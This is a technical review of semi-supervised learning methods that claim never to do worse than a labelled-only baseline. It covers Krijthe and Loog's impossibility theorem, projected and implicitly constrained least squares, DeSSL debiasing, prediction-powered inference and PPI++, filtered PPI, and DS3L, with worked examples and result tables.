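1. Take any classifier other than the baseline. Its loss on the labelled data is higher, because the baseline is the only one with the lowest loss.
2. Now choose labels for the unlabelled points. If the new classifier gives a point a higher score than the baseline did, make its label −1. If the score is lower, make the label +1. Either way the margin shrinks, so the loss on that point rises or stays the same.
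3. Under this labelling, the new classifier's total loss is higher than the baseline's.

Suppose the baseline gives an email a score of 1 for "spam" and a new classifier gives it a score of 2. The logistic loss falls from 0.31 to 0.13 if the email is spam, but rises from 1.31 to 2.13 if it isn't. Any change to the score lowers the loss in one case and raises it in the other.

The labelling in the proof looks contrived, since it makes every change a mistake. But Krijthe and Loog also found a more natural labelling that rules out improvement. Let φ be the loss, φ′ its slope and s the baseline's score on an unlabelled point. If the point has probability q of being positive, adding it to the training data changes the slope of the total loss with respect to the score by

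qφ′(s) − (1 − q)φ′(−s).

This is zero when

q = φ′(−s) / (φ′(s) + φ′(−s)).

For a loss that never increases, neither slope is positive, so q lies between 0 and 1 and is a valid soft label. (If both slopes are zero, any q in that range works.) When all the unlabelled points have these soft labels, training on the full dataset gives the baseline again. Any other classifier is therefore worse than the baseline for that labelling.

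For logistic regression, q is the probability that the baseline already predicts, so the email with a score of 1 gets a soft label of 73% spam. Logistic regression therefore has no safe improvement, because the baseline's probabilities might already be right. A model trained on few labels is unlikely to get them exactly right, but the possibility isn't absurd. For a support vector machine, a point with a score between −1 and 1 gets a soft label of 50%, and a point outside that range gets the class that the baseline predicts.

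The assumption that no other classifier ties with the baseline is necessary. Suppose a classifier with score wx is trained with hinge loss, without a penalty on large weights, and the only labelled point is a positive one at x = 1. Any weight of 1 or more has zero loss, so training might return a weight of 3. If there is also an unlabelled point at x = 1, reducing the weight to 2 keeps the loss on that point at zero if it is positive and lowers it from 4 to 3 if it is negative. An ordinary support vector machine penalises large weights, which normally prevents such ties.

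### Why squared loss sometimes allows it

The squared loss, (1 − margin)², is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises on both sides, so it penalises a score for being too high even when the predicted class is right. If the baseline gives a point a score of 2, that is too high whether the label is +1 or −1, and lowering it to 1.5 reduces the loss in both cases. The soft label q = (s + 1)/2 is above 1 when s is above 1, so no real labelling of that point would lead back to the baseline. The absolute loss, |1 − margin|, also rises beyond a margin of 1 and sometimes allows a safe improvement.

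Suppose again that the score is wx, and that the only labelled point is at x = 1 with label +1. The baseline weight is 1, which fits that point perfectly. Now add an unlabelled point at x = 2. If its label is t, training on both points gives a weight of (1 + 2t)/5. As t goes from −1 to +1, the weight goes from −0.2 to 0.6, so no label could produce the baseline's weight of 1. Moving the weight to 0.6, the nearest value in that range, changes the total squared loss as follows.

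| True label of the unlabelled point | Loss with weight 1 (baseline) | Loss with weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 9 | 5 |

The loss falls in both cases. But both weights are positive, so both points keep their predicted class, and the number of correct answers stays the same.

Accuracy on new examples can even get worse. Suppose the score is a + wx, with a negative labelled point at x = 0 and a positive one at x = 1. The baseline fits both perfectly and puts the boundary at 0.5. It gives an unlabelled point at x = 10 a score of 19. The best worst-case choice lowers that score to about 1.1, which cuts the total loss from 324 to 1.8 if the point is positive and from 400 to 6.2 if it is negative. But this also flattens the line and moves the boundary to 0.91. The three points keep their predicted classes, but every new example between 0.5 and 0.91 switches from positive to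 negative, which is an error if 0.5 was the right boundary.

Krijthe and Loog concede that the improvement may come from a range of scores where squared loss is a poor guide to errors. They reply that ordinary least squares classifiers have the same weakness and are still often about as accurate as support vector machines. *On Measuring and Quantifying Performance* (2017) recommends measuring both the loss and the error rate on test data, which would reveal cases like the one above.

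Seeger and others argued earlier that a classifier which models only the labels given the features can't benefit from unlabelled data without extra assumptions. The squared loss result makes least squares a counterexample, at least if a lower squared loss counts as a benefit. Krijthe and Loog say that it also contradicts the work of Ben-David and colleagues. This is less convincing, because that work studied how many labels a learner needs to reach a low error rate, and a lower squared loss on a given set of points doesn't reduce that number.

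### Projected and constrained least squares

With many features, the possible weights no longer form a simple range. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *Projected Estimators for Robust Semi-supervised Classification*, consider every set of weights that training could produce under some labelling of the unlabelled points, including soft labels. One of these is the oracle, the weights that the true labels would give. Their method moves the baseline to the nearest of these sets. It measures the distance between two sets of weights by adding up the squared differences between their scores on all the labelled and unlabelled points.

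The proof uses the same geometry as SAFER's, but this set always contains the oracle, whereas SAFER's may not contain the truth. Because the set is also convex, moving the baseline to the nearest member never takes it further from the oracle. Under the true labels, the squared loss of any weights is the oracle's loss plus their squared distance from the oracle, so closer weights have a lower loss.

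The method is also the maximin choice over all labellings. It has no settings to tune, which is useful when labels are scarce. Finding the weights again means solving a quadratic program. The guarantee still holds if the baseline includes a penalty on large weights.

The method differs from the baseline more often when the baseline's scores are extreme. With labels of −1 and +1 and at least as many unlabelled points as features, the method is certain to improve on the baseline if the baseline's average squared score on the unlabelled points is above 1. Extreme scores are common when a model is trained with few labels and no penalty on large weights. A suitable penalty makes the baseline's scores smaller, so a guaranteed improvement is less likely.

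A less cautious method, implicitly constrained least squares (ICLS), searches the same set but chooses the weights with the lowest loss on the labelled points alone. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* proves ICLS safe only for a model with one feature and no intercept, and only if that feature's distribution is known exactly. Then the possible weights form an interval that contains the best weight for the whole population, so moving the baseline to the nearest end of the interval cannot make the model worse. This guarantee covers new examples, unlike the one for the projection method.

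Suppose the feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the labels are 0 and 1. The interval then runs from about −0.4 to 0.4. If the only labelled example is a positive one at x, the baseline weight is 1/x, which is outside the interval whenever x is between −2.5 and 2.5, as it is for about 99% of the population. With more labels, the baseline is less likely to be outside the interval and the gain shrinks.

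### Results on real datasets

Krijthe and Loog compared the two methods on 16 datasets, using five more labels than features for each. This meant many labels for some datasets, such as 246 for a set of digit images with 241 features. Krijthe and Loog also tested self-learning, another name for self-training.

| Method | Average error rate | Significantly better / no difference / worse than its baseline |
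|---|---|---|
| Least squares, labelled data only | 35% | – |
| Self-learning | 31% | 9 / 5 / 2 |
| Projection | 33% | 10 / 6 / 0 |
| ICLS | 26% | 13 / 3 / 0 |
| Support vector machine, labelled data only | 22% | – |
| TSVM | 22% | 5 / 8 / 3 |

Neither Delft method was significantly worse than the baseline on any dataset. The projection method, which has the stronger theorem, brought much smaller improvements than ICLS. In a separate test with 100 repeats per dataset, the projection method lowered the squared loss on the labelled and unlabelled data every time. Self-learning did about as well on average but sometimes raised the loss. On Ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals, self-learning's squared loss on new examples kept falling as Krijthe and Loog added unlabelled data, but its error rate began to rise.

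The table also shows that the least squares baseline was weak. An ordinary support vector machine, which ignored the unlabelled data, had a lower average error rate than ICLS. On the digit images with 241 features, ICLS cut the baseline's error rate from 42% to 20%, but the support vector machine's was only 6%. The baseline had no penalty on large weights and barely more labels than features, which makes its estimates unstable. Some of the gain from ICLS probably came from stabilising those estimates, which a penalty might have done without any unlabelled data.

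The average results also don't show how often ICLS did worse than the baseline. In another experiment on the same datasets, its error rate was higher than the baseline's in 75 of 1,600 repeats, compared with 261 for self-learning. Almost all of those 75 repeats were on four datasets, and on two of these ICLS did worse in about a quarter of the repeats. Each repeat averaged the results of ten models trained on different labelled samples, so someone training a single model could do worse than the baseline more often.

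No semi-supervised method can guarantee every user better predictions on new examples, because even correct labels can sometimes hurt by chance. On one of the four datasets, a model trained with the true labels of all the unlabelled points still did worse than the baseline in 11 of 100 repeats.

ICLS is less reliable when there are fewer labels than features. With ten labels, its error rate fell as the unlabelled data increased, then rose to a peak when the total number of examples was close to the number of features, and did not fully recover afterwards. Ordinary least squares has the same peak as the number of labelled examples grows, so even adding correctly labelled data can make that classifier worse over that range. ICLS depends on the assumption that more labelled data produces a better classifier, which is false near the peak. This is a serious limitation, because people most want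 to use unlabelled data when they have few labels.

### Whether users need so strict a standard

Krijthe and Loog's standard protects a user's particular dataset, but it also requires safety under implausible labellings. If 100 of 200 randomly chosen labelled examples are positive, it is practically impossible for 1,000 unlabelled examples from the same source to be all negative. A strictly safe method must still do no worse than the baseline under that labelling. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* suggests excluding labellings whose class proportions are very unlikely given the labelled sample. This could allow larger gains, but with a small chance of harm.

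That compromise might help with squared loss, but it would probably do little for logistic regression, where the soft labels that rule out improvement are the baseline's own predicted probabilities. These usually imply class proportions close to those in the labelled sample, so restricting the proportions would not exclude them. A safe improvement is possible only under an assumption that excludes the case where the baseline is already right.

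S4VM's low-density assumption can do this, which is why S4VM can change the baseline's predictions and still guarantee at least as many correct answers. The assumption is often false, yet S4VM was never significantly worse than its baseline in its main experiment, and neither were the two Delft methods in theirs. The datasets and baselines differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that the stricter theorem made the Delft methods safer in practice. S4VM also worked with as few as ten labels.

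Another way to relax the standard is to require improvement only on average over many samples, which Krijthe and Loog agree might be possible where strict safety is not. They cite a version of logistic regression by Sokolovska and colleagues that, in large samples, has a variance no higher than the ordinary version's. It uses the unlabelled data to reweight the labelled examples so that their features better match the population. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns every labelling of a particular dataset. Schmutz and colleagues describe a similar result for generative models by Fox-Roberts and Rosten, whose estimate of the likelihood is unbiased and has a lower variance than the baseline's, whatever the distribution of the data. *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration* (2026) proved that a regression method using pseudo-labels can have a smaller worst-case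 expected error over a class of distributions than any method that uses labelled data alone.

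## Correcting predicted labels with a small labelled sample

If safety only has to hold on average over many samples, a method can also use the labelled examples to measure how wrong a model's predicted labels are, and then subtract that error.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, and specialists have checked a random 100 of them for a disease and found it in 20. A language model flags the disease in 30% of the 9,900 unchecked records and in 26 of the 100 checked ones. The model's rate on the checked records is six points too high, so subtracting six from 30 gives an estimated disease rate of 24%.

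Doing the same sum in a different order shows why this helps. The model's rate is four points lower on the checked records than on the rest, so the specialists' sample probably has too few ill patients. Their estimate of 20% should therefore go up by four points, which gives 24% again. Statisticians call the model's rate a control variate, which is a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the one we want and whose true average we know well.

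A weight λ sets how much of the four points to add to the specialists' 20%. With λ = 1 the estimate is 24%, and with λ = 0.5 it is 22%. If the model's answers were coin flips, the best weight would be 0, which leaves the 20% unchanged. The specialists must have checked a random sample whatever the weight, because otherwise the model's rate might differ between the two sets of records for reasons other than chance.

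### Removing the bias from the training objective

A model's risk is also an average, so Schmutz and colleagues apply this correction to it. Let L(θ; x, y) be the loss on a labelled example for a model with parameters θ, and let H(θ; x) be the penalty on an unlabelled one. With simple pseudo-labels, H is the loss the model would have if its own predicted label were correct. Most semi-supervised deep learning methods minimise

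(1/nₗ) Σ L(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/nᵤ) Σ H(θ; xⱼ),

where the first sum covers the nₗ labelled examples and the second covers the nᵤ unlabelled ones. The expected value of this objective is R(θ) + λE[H(θ; X)], so it is a biased estimate of the true risk R(θ). More data of both kinds won't remove the bias. In one test, Schmutz and colleagues used 25,000 labelled and 25,000 unlabelled points from two slightly overlapping classes. A network trained on the labelled points alone learned the true class probabilities, but adding pseudo-labels made it underestimate one class over part of the range.

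Their remedy, DeSSL, also computes H on the labelled examples and subtracts it:

(1/nₗ) Σ L(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/nᵤ) Σ H(θ; xⱼ) − (λ/nₗ) Σ H(θ; xᵢ).

The proof that this is unbiased is short.

1. If labels are missing completely at random, the labelled and unlabelled examples have the same distribution of features.
2. H depends only on the features, so its average has the same expected value on both sets. The two H terms therefore cancel in expectation, for any λ.
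3. That leaves the average loss on the labelled examples, which has expected value R(θ).

The proof holds even if the classes don't form clusters and the pseudo-labels are poor. On the overlapping classes, the debiased network learned the correct probabilities.

Schmutz and colleagues show that training with the subtraction amounts to minimising the labelled loss while requiring H to have the same average on the labelled and unlabelled sets. With pseudo-labels, this constraint encourages the network to be about as confident on unlabelled examples as on labelled ones, which should limit the overconfidence that leads to confirmation bias.

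### How much the correction can reduce the variance

The baseline is already unbiased, so the correction is useful only if it reduces the variance. For a fixed model, the variance of the debiased risk is

(1/nₗ) [Var(L) − 2λ Cov(L, H) + λ²(n/nᵤ) Var(H)],

where n is the total number of examples. The middle term is the benefit of H rising and falling with L, and the last term is the noise that H adds. The best weight is

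λ* = (nᵤ/n) Cov(L, H) / Var(H).

With this weight, the variance is the baseline's multiplied by

1 − (nᵤ/n)ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between L and H. Suppose 90% of the examples are unlabelled. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by 22.5%, the same as having 29% more labels. A correlation of 0.9 cuts it by 73%, the same as having 3.7 times as many. If the correlation were perfect, the estimate would be as precise as if every example had a label.

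The debiased risk is unbiased for every λ, but its variance is lower than the baseline's only when λ is between 0 and 2λ*. Above 2λ*, its variance is higher.

These formulas apply to a model chosen without looking at the data. Training chooses a model that fits the labelled examples, so its errors on them understate its errors elsewhere. Schmutz and colleagues therefore prove separately that, in large samples, a trained model's parameters converge to the best ones and a suitable λ makes their total variance no higher than the baseline's. They also bound the true risk for finite samples, but the bound depends on how flexible the model is and is likely to be loose for a large neural network.

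### Results on images

Schmutz and colleagues ran their main test on FixMatch. In this method, a network predicts a label from a slightly altered copy of an image, such as a flipped one. If the prediction is confident enough, the network trains to give the same label to a heavily altered copy of the same image.

When they debiased the original FixMatch, training was unstable and the models were much worse than the baseline. They blame a weak correlation between L and H, because FixMatch alters labelled images only slightly and unlabelled ones heavily. A more direct cause may be that the objective subtracts the loss on heavily altered labelled images. That loss has no upper limit, so a flexible network can keep lowering the objective by getting those images wrong, even though the objective is unbiased.

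Their modified FixMatch computes half of the labelled loss on heavily altered copies of the labelled images and sets λ to ½. When a confident pseudo-label is correct, the subtraction now just cancels that half. They used 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, with five splits of the data, and 10,000 labels on CIFAR-100, with one split.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 worst class | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 worst class |
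|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.27% | 70.08% | 62.62% | 28% |
| Modified FixMatch | 93.87% | 82.25% | 69.28% | 23% |
| Modified FixMatch, debiased | 95.44% | 87.16% | 71.22% | 31% |
| Original FixMatch | 95.48% | 86.88% | 71.93% | 29% |

Debiasing clearly improved the modified FixMatch, and the difference on CIFAR-10 was statistically significant. The modification had reduced accuracy, though, and the debiased version only matched the original FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100. The correction seems to do little harm to accuracy, but these results don't show that it improves on the best biased method.

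The results were also mixed on five small sets of medical images, with 78 to 1,700 labels. Plain pseudo-labels gave lower accuracy than the baseline on four of the five, by up to 1.4 points. The debiased version was more accurate than the baseline on four, by up to 1.1 points, and about half a point less accurate on the fifth. Its AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks examples, was slightly worse than the baseline's on four of the five. All the differences between the debiased version and the baseline were within the margins of error, so these results neither confirm nor refute the claim that it is safe.

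### Unequal effects across classes

Debiasing reversed the modified FixMatch's drop in accuracy on the worst CIFAR-100 class, but the eight-point difference comes from a single run and amounts to eight test images.

The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence because they are averages over five splits. Schmutz and colleagues used a measure from Zhu and colleagues called the benefit ratio, which divides a class's gain from semi-supervised learning by the gain it would get if every training example had a correct label. A ratio of 1 means the unlabelled data were as useful as labelled data, and a negative ratio means they usually did harm.

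With the modified FixMatch, the ratio was 0.88 for aeroplanes, which the baseline already classified fairly well, but only 0.53 for dogs and 0.56 for cats. Debiasing raised these to 0.94, 0.81 and 0.78, and reduced the standard deviation of the ratio across the ten classes from 0.12 to 0.06. Schmutz and colleagues explain that FixMatch accepts only predictions above a fixed confidence level, so easy classes supply more of the pseudo-labels. The subtracted term discourages overconfidence in those classes.

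DermaMNIST, one of the five medical sets, shows how overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm. Its images show skin conditions, and one class is much more common than the others. With 1,000 labels, pseudo-labels left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.9% against 69.0% for the baseline, but reduced balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, from 26.9% to 22.0%. The pseudo-labels contained too many examples of the common class, so the network failed to learn the rare ones. With debiased pseudo-labels, overall accuracy was 69.3% and balanced accuracy was 28.8%.

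Debiasing avoided that loss here, but its theorems concern the average risk, so they don't guarantee protection for rare classes. A rare class also has few labelled examples, which makes it hard to measure how wrong its pseudo-labels are.

### Estimating averages with prediction-powered inference

In the hospital example, the aim was to estimate a single rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the same correction for such problems. Their method, usually shortened to PPI, estimates an average from n labels y and predictions f as

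(1/n) Σ yᵢ + (1/N) Σ fⱼ − (1/n) Σ fᵢ,

where the middle sum covers the N unlabelled examples. Its expected value is E[Y] + E[F] − E[F] = E[Y], however bad the predictions are. The method also provides confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients, without assumptions about the model that made the predictions.

*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared PPI with methods proposed in 2020 for the same purpose. PPI's intervals contained the true value as often as they should. The older methods were reliable only under very strong assumptions, such as the prediction model being exactly right. Training the prediction model on data from the same population wasn't enough.

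For other quantities, PPI minimises a corrected loss. *PPI++* (2023) writes this loss in the same form as the debiased risk with λ = 1, where H is the loss on the predicted label. The main difference is that PPI takes its predictions from a fixed outside model, whereas the pseudo-labels in DeSSL come from the network being trained and change as it learns.

PPI is unbiased but can still do worse than the baseline, the plain average of the labels. With unlimited unlabelled data, PPI's variance is Var(Y − F)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for the baseline. If the predictions vary as much as the labels, PPI has the lower variance only when the correlation between the two is above 0.5.

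The extended method, also called PPI++, fixes this by adding a weight, which *FAB-PPI* (2025) describes as a control variate parameter. PPI++ multiplies the correction by

λ = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) Var(F)],

using estimates from the data. This is the best weight for the debiased risk, with the label and its prediction in place of L and H. A weight of 1 gives PPI and a weight of 0 gives the baseline. With the exact best weight and unlimited unlabelled data, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times the baseline's, which can't be higher. As the number of labels grows, the estimated weight approaches the best one. *PPI++* therefore promised intervals that "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data".

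### Why PPI++ can do worse with few labels

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that that promise holds only in large samples. PPI++ estimates the covariance between labels and predictions from the labelled examples, and with few labels the estimate is poor. If the predictions are useless, the best weight is 0, but the estimated weight will almost never be exactly 0, so PPI++ adds some of the predictions' random variation to an estimate that was better without it.

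Mani and colleagues calculated the cost exactly. Write c for the true covariance and ĉ for its estimate. If labels and predictions jointly follow a bell curve and there are unlimited unlabelled data, the variance of PPI++ is

Var(Y)/n − c²/(n Var(F)) + E[(ĉ − c)²]/(n Var(F)).

The three terms are the baseline's variance, the gain from the predictions and the loss from misjudging them. PPI++ therefore beats the baseline only if c² is greater than the expected squared error in ĉ. For bell-curve data, that error is [c² + Var(Y)Var(F)]/(n − 1). Substituting it and rearranging gives

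(n − 2)c² > Var(Y)Var(F), or |ρ| > 1/√(n − 2).

The correlation must therefore be above 0.2 with 27 labels and above 0.1 with 102 labels. A finite pool of unlabelled data raises the threshold slightly, for example to 0.201 with 27 labels and 1,000 unlabelled examples.

The possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain. With 27 labels, useless predictions raise the variance by about 4%, while predictions with a correlation of 0.8 cut it by 58%. Someone with good reason to trust the predictions should probably use PPI++. But they can't determine from the labelled sample alone whether the correlation is high enough. If the true correlation is zero, the correlation measured in n examples typically differs from zero by about 1/√(n − 1), which is almost exactly the threshold.

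Using the same labels to choose the weight and compute the estimate causes another problem. Mani and colleagues prove that the usual variance formula for PPI++ then gives a lower value than the baseline's, even if the true variance is higher, so the user sees a narrower confidence interval whether or not the predictions helped. If the data aren't normally distributed, reusing the labels can also bias the estimate.

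Cross-fitting avoids the bias and the misleadingly narrow intervals. It splits the labelled examples into two halves, estimates the weight on one half and applies it to the other. It then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Each weight is estimated from only half the labels, so the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2) and PPI++ needs twice as many labels to break even.

| Correlation between predictions and labels | Labels needed to break even | Labels needed with cross-fitting |
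|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 204 |
| 0.05 | 402 | 804 |

PPI++ can need more labels on real data than the bell-curve formula implies. Mani and colleagues tested it on a protein dataset with yes-or-no labels and predictions from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. The correlation was 0.81, so the formula implies an improvement from four labels, or eight with cross-fitting. PPI++ began to help at ten labels, or 20 with cross-fitting. On a dataset of galaxies, it began to help at six labels, or 12 with cross-fitting. When they made the protein predictions noisier, PPI++ needed more labels to match the baseline.

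The intervals were also too narrow, as the theory predicts. With 20 labels from the protein data, the PPI++ intervals without cross-fitting contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than those from the baseline or the cross-fitted version. Yet the estimates tended to be more accurate without cross-fitting, so skipping it may be reasonable for someone who doesn't need to know how far off the estimate could be.

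Mani and colleagues note that PPI for averages is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator, and that PPI++ matches a method from the 1970s. In a 1981 paper on control variates, Lavenberg and Welch worked out how much variance estimating the weight adds when the data are normally distributed. The exact formula for the cross-fitted version, which works for almost any distribution, is new.

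The formula lets users work out whether PPI++ will help, but they have to assume how good the predictions are. With yes-or-no labels, they must assume how often the model predicts "yes" and how often its "yes" and "no" predictions are each right. In one example, Mani and colleagues considered a range of plausible values. With 20 labels, the best choice among the baseline, PPI and PPI++ depended on which values were true. With 50 labels, PPI++ was best across the whole range.

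### The same difficulty in training

Mani and colleagues point out that their argument also applies to fitting a model, because training relies on an average gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters). DeSSL therefore faces the same problem. Schmutz and colleagues tried to estimate the best λ from a few labels and found the results "extremely unstable". The best λ also changes as the network learns, so they would have had to estimate it again at every step. Choosing it on the training labels would also reintroduce bias into the objective, unless they split the data or kept some labels aside.

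They calculated the best λ on the CIFAR-10 test set, which nobody could do in practice. It was 0.66 for FixMatch, 1.67 for a method that penalises uncertain predictions and 31.16 for simple pseudo-labels. Common choices such as λ = 1 are below twice the best value for all three, so they would lower the variance. This supports the usual settings on CIFAR-10, but the best value differs so much between methods that it is risky to assume a setting will suit a new dataset.

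### Using only some of the predictions

A single weight can also waste information if the predictions are better for some examples than for others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome rises with the feature, but the predictions are high whenever the feature is far from its average in either direction. Higher predictions therefore go with higher outcomes when the feature is above average and with lower outcomes when it is below. These patterns cancel, so the overall correlation is zero and PPI++ gives no improvement. Using only the predictions for examples whose feature is above average cuts the variance by up to 16%.

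Filtered prediction-powered inference first shifts the predictions so that they average zero. It then keeps positive predictions where the expected outcome is above average and negative predictions where it is below average, and replaces the rest with zero. It applies this rule to both labelled and unlabelled examples, so the correction still cancels in expectation if the rule was fixed in advance.

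One of Xu and Sun's simulations shows how much this can matter. There are four equally common groups.

| Group | Average outcome | Prediction | Filtered prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The overall average outcome is 3, so only the prediction for group 3 is on the right side of it. Within each group, outcomes have a variance of 1. With the best weight and unlimited unlabelled data, using all the predictions would reduce the variance by about 0.1%, while using only the filtered ones would reduce it by 67%.

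But the filter requires an estimate of the average outcome in each group, and that estimate could itself serve as the prediction. In this example, accurate group averages alone would reduce the variance by 96%. Filtering makes more sense when the labelled data can show whether an outcome is likely to be above or below average, but not by how much.

Xu and Sun prove that the filtered method has a lower variance than PPI++ in large samples, provided it can learn which predictions to keep. If it learns this from the same labels that it uses for the final estimate, its mistakes must quickly become rare as the number of labels grows. Using separate labels for the two steps removes that condition but leaves fewer for the estimate. The theorem covers only large samples, so it doesn't rule out harm in small ones, where PPI++ also fails.

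They also tested the method on human judgements from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The aim was to estimate how often people preferred the answers of GPT-4-1106-Preview, an older OpenAI model, to those of its rivals. In 5,360 comparisons, excluding ties, it won about 76% of the time. A newer model, GPT-5.2, predicted the human choice correctly in 72% of these comparisons, which is less accurate than always choosing GPT-4-1106-Preview. The correlation between its predictions and the human choices was only 0.18.

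With a correlation that low, even perfect weighting and unlimited unlabelled data would reduce the variance by only about 3%. In tests with 100 to 500 human labels, PPI++ still improved slightly on using those labels alone. The filtered method had clearly lower errors than PPI++ in every setting. Its filter was a classifier that predicted from the text whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the human judge. Training that classifier also takes human labels, so the comparison is fair only if those labels came out of the same budget.

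## Checking against labelled data and falling back to the baseline

A labelled sample can also help decide whether to use the extra data. If a model trained with unlabelled data does worse than the baseline on labelled examples, we can give the unlabelled data less weight or go back to the baseline. Unlike S4VM's fallback, this check uses real labels, so it can detect an error that all the candidate labellings share.

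### How DS3L weights unlabelled examples

*Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces DS3L, a method designed for class mismatch that makes this decision separately for each unlabelled example during training.

DS3L trains a classifier with parameters θ and a weighting function w(x; α) with parameters α. The function looks at an unlabelled example's features and decides how much the example should count. For a given α, the classifier minimises

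Σ L(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ w(xⱼ; α) H(θ; xⱼ).

As in DeSSL, L is the loss on a labelled example and H is the penalty on an unlabelled one. Call the resulting classifier θ̂(α). DS3L then looks for the α whose classifier has the lowest loss on the labelled examples:

α̂ = argmin over α of Σ L(θ̂(α); xᵢ, yᵢ).

The first problem is called the inner problem and the second the outer problem. If photographs of lorries make a classifier worse at telling cats from dogs, reducing their weights should lower the outer loss. When all the weights are zero, the inner problem is the same as training the baseline.

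An exact solution would require training a new network for every α, so DS3L alternates between two small steps.

1. It keeps α fixed and moves θ one gradient step down the inner loss.
2. It computes the labelled loss of the updated classifier and adjusts α in the direction that would have made this loss lower.

The second step is possible because the updated θ depends on the weights in the first step. Let η be the step size, g the gradient of the labelled loss after the update, and gⱼ the gradient of H for example j. As that example's weight increases, the labelled loss changes at a rate of −η g·gⱼ. The weight should therefore rise if the two gradients point in similar directions and fall if they point in opposite ones.

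Suppose the network has two parameters and g is (2, 1). An unlabelled example with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product with g of 3, which pushes its weight up. For an example with gradient (−1, 1), the dot product is −1, which pushes its weight down. Because one function produces all the weights, changing α to adjust one example's weight also changes the weights of similar examples. Guo and colleagues estimate that DS3L takes about three times as long to train as ordinary semi-supervised deep learning.

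### Results with unseen classes

In their first experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a network to recognise six of the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used 60 labelled images, ten for each of the six digits, and 30,000 unlabelled ones, and varied the share of unlabelled images that showed the other four digits. The second experiment used the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, with 2,400 labelled images and 20,000 unlabelled ones, some of which showed vehicles. In both experiments, H penalised the network for changing its prediction when noise was added to an image.

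When 40% of the unlabelled images came from unseen classes, many of the five existing methods tested did worse than the baseline. DS3L still beat the baseline when more than 60% came from unseen classes. It also stayed above the baseline when combined with each of four existing methods. Each test was run five times, but the accuracies were published only as graphs.

The DS3L paper does report how well the weights identify unseen classes. On CIFAR-10, with 60% of the unlabelled images from unseen classes, DS3L ranked a random image from an unseen class above one from a known class by weight 10.5% of the time. Ranking images by a supervised network's confidence made this mistake 15.0% of the time. On MNIST, the figures were 3.6% for DS3L and 7.3% for the supervised network.

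Later tests by the developers of rival methods were less favourable to DS3L. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Weight-aware Distillation under Class Distribution Mismatch* (2023) compared it with a baseline when 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the unlabelled images came from unseen classes.

| Task | Baseline accuracy | DS3L accuracy across the four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes from CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 90.8% to 92.5% |
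| Twenty classes from CIFAR-100 | 37.0% | 23.9% to 26.2% |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes, with unseen classes from other collections | 66.8% | 49.0% to 51.5% |

DS3L did worse than the baseline in all twelve comparisons, even when only 20% of the images came from unseen classes. The network was smaller than the one Guo and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10, and developers have little incentive to tune a competitor's method well. Still, a safe method shouldn't need careful tuning to avoid losing 13 points.

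*On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) found mixed results for DS3L. On CIFAR-100 with 50 known classes, DS3L beat the baseline by 0.5 to 2.0 points at every level of mismatch. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it did worse than the baseline when all the unlabelled images came from unseen classes. Setting every weight to zero would have avoided this harm, but DS3L didn't do this. On two larger image collections, DS3L was too slow to finish in a reasonable time.

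### What the safety theorem guarantees

Guo and colleagues base their claim that DS3L is "never worse than learning from merely labeled data" on a theorem that covers only the labelled training examples. It shows that DS3L matches the baseline's loss on those examples, which is already the lowest possible. If only one set of parameters reaches that minimum, an exact solution to DS3L's problem is the baseline itself.

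Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the labelled loss is (θ − 3)² and the unlabelled penalty is (θ − 5)². If the unlabelled data have weight w, the inner problem gives

θ = (3 + 5w)/(1 + w).

A weight of 1 gives θ = 4 and a labelled loss of 1, while a weight of 0 gives θ = 3 and a labelled loss of 0. DS3L would therefore set the weight to 0 and discard the useful unlabelled data, even if 4 is the best value for the whole population.

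A large network can fit a small labelled sample almost perfectly with many different sets of parameters. The outer loss, which is measured on that sample, is close to zero for all of them, so it is little help in choosing between sets of example weights. Any improvement in the experiments probably comes from the approximate procedure, which adjusts the example weights while the outer loss is still falling. The safety theorem assumes an exact solution, so it doesn't cover this procedure.

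Guo and colleagues also state that, under certain conditions on the losses, the labelled loss never rises from one step to the next. This is false in general. In the example above, if θ has reached 3 and w is still positive, the next step moves θ towards 5 and the labelled loss rises. *Meta-Semi* (2020) uses a similar weighting method and proves that it converges to a stationary point of the labelled loss, where the gradient is zero. Ordinary supervised training is also meant to reach such a point, so the proof is not evidence that the unlabelled data help.

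Shi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning for 3D Point Cloud Understanding*, also object that DS3L uses the same labels for both the inner and outer problems, which makes zero weights a trivial solution. They instead compute the outer loss on labelled examples held out from the inner training. If the held-out labels in the example favoured θ = 4.2, the method would set w to 1.5 instead of 0.

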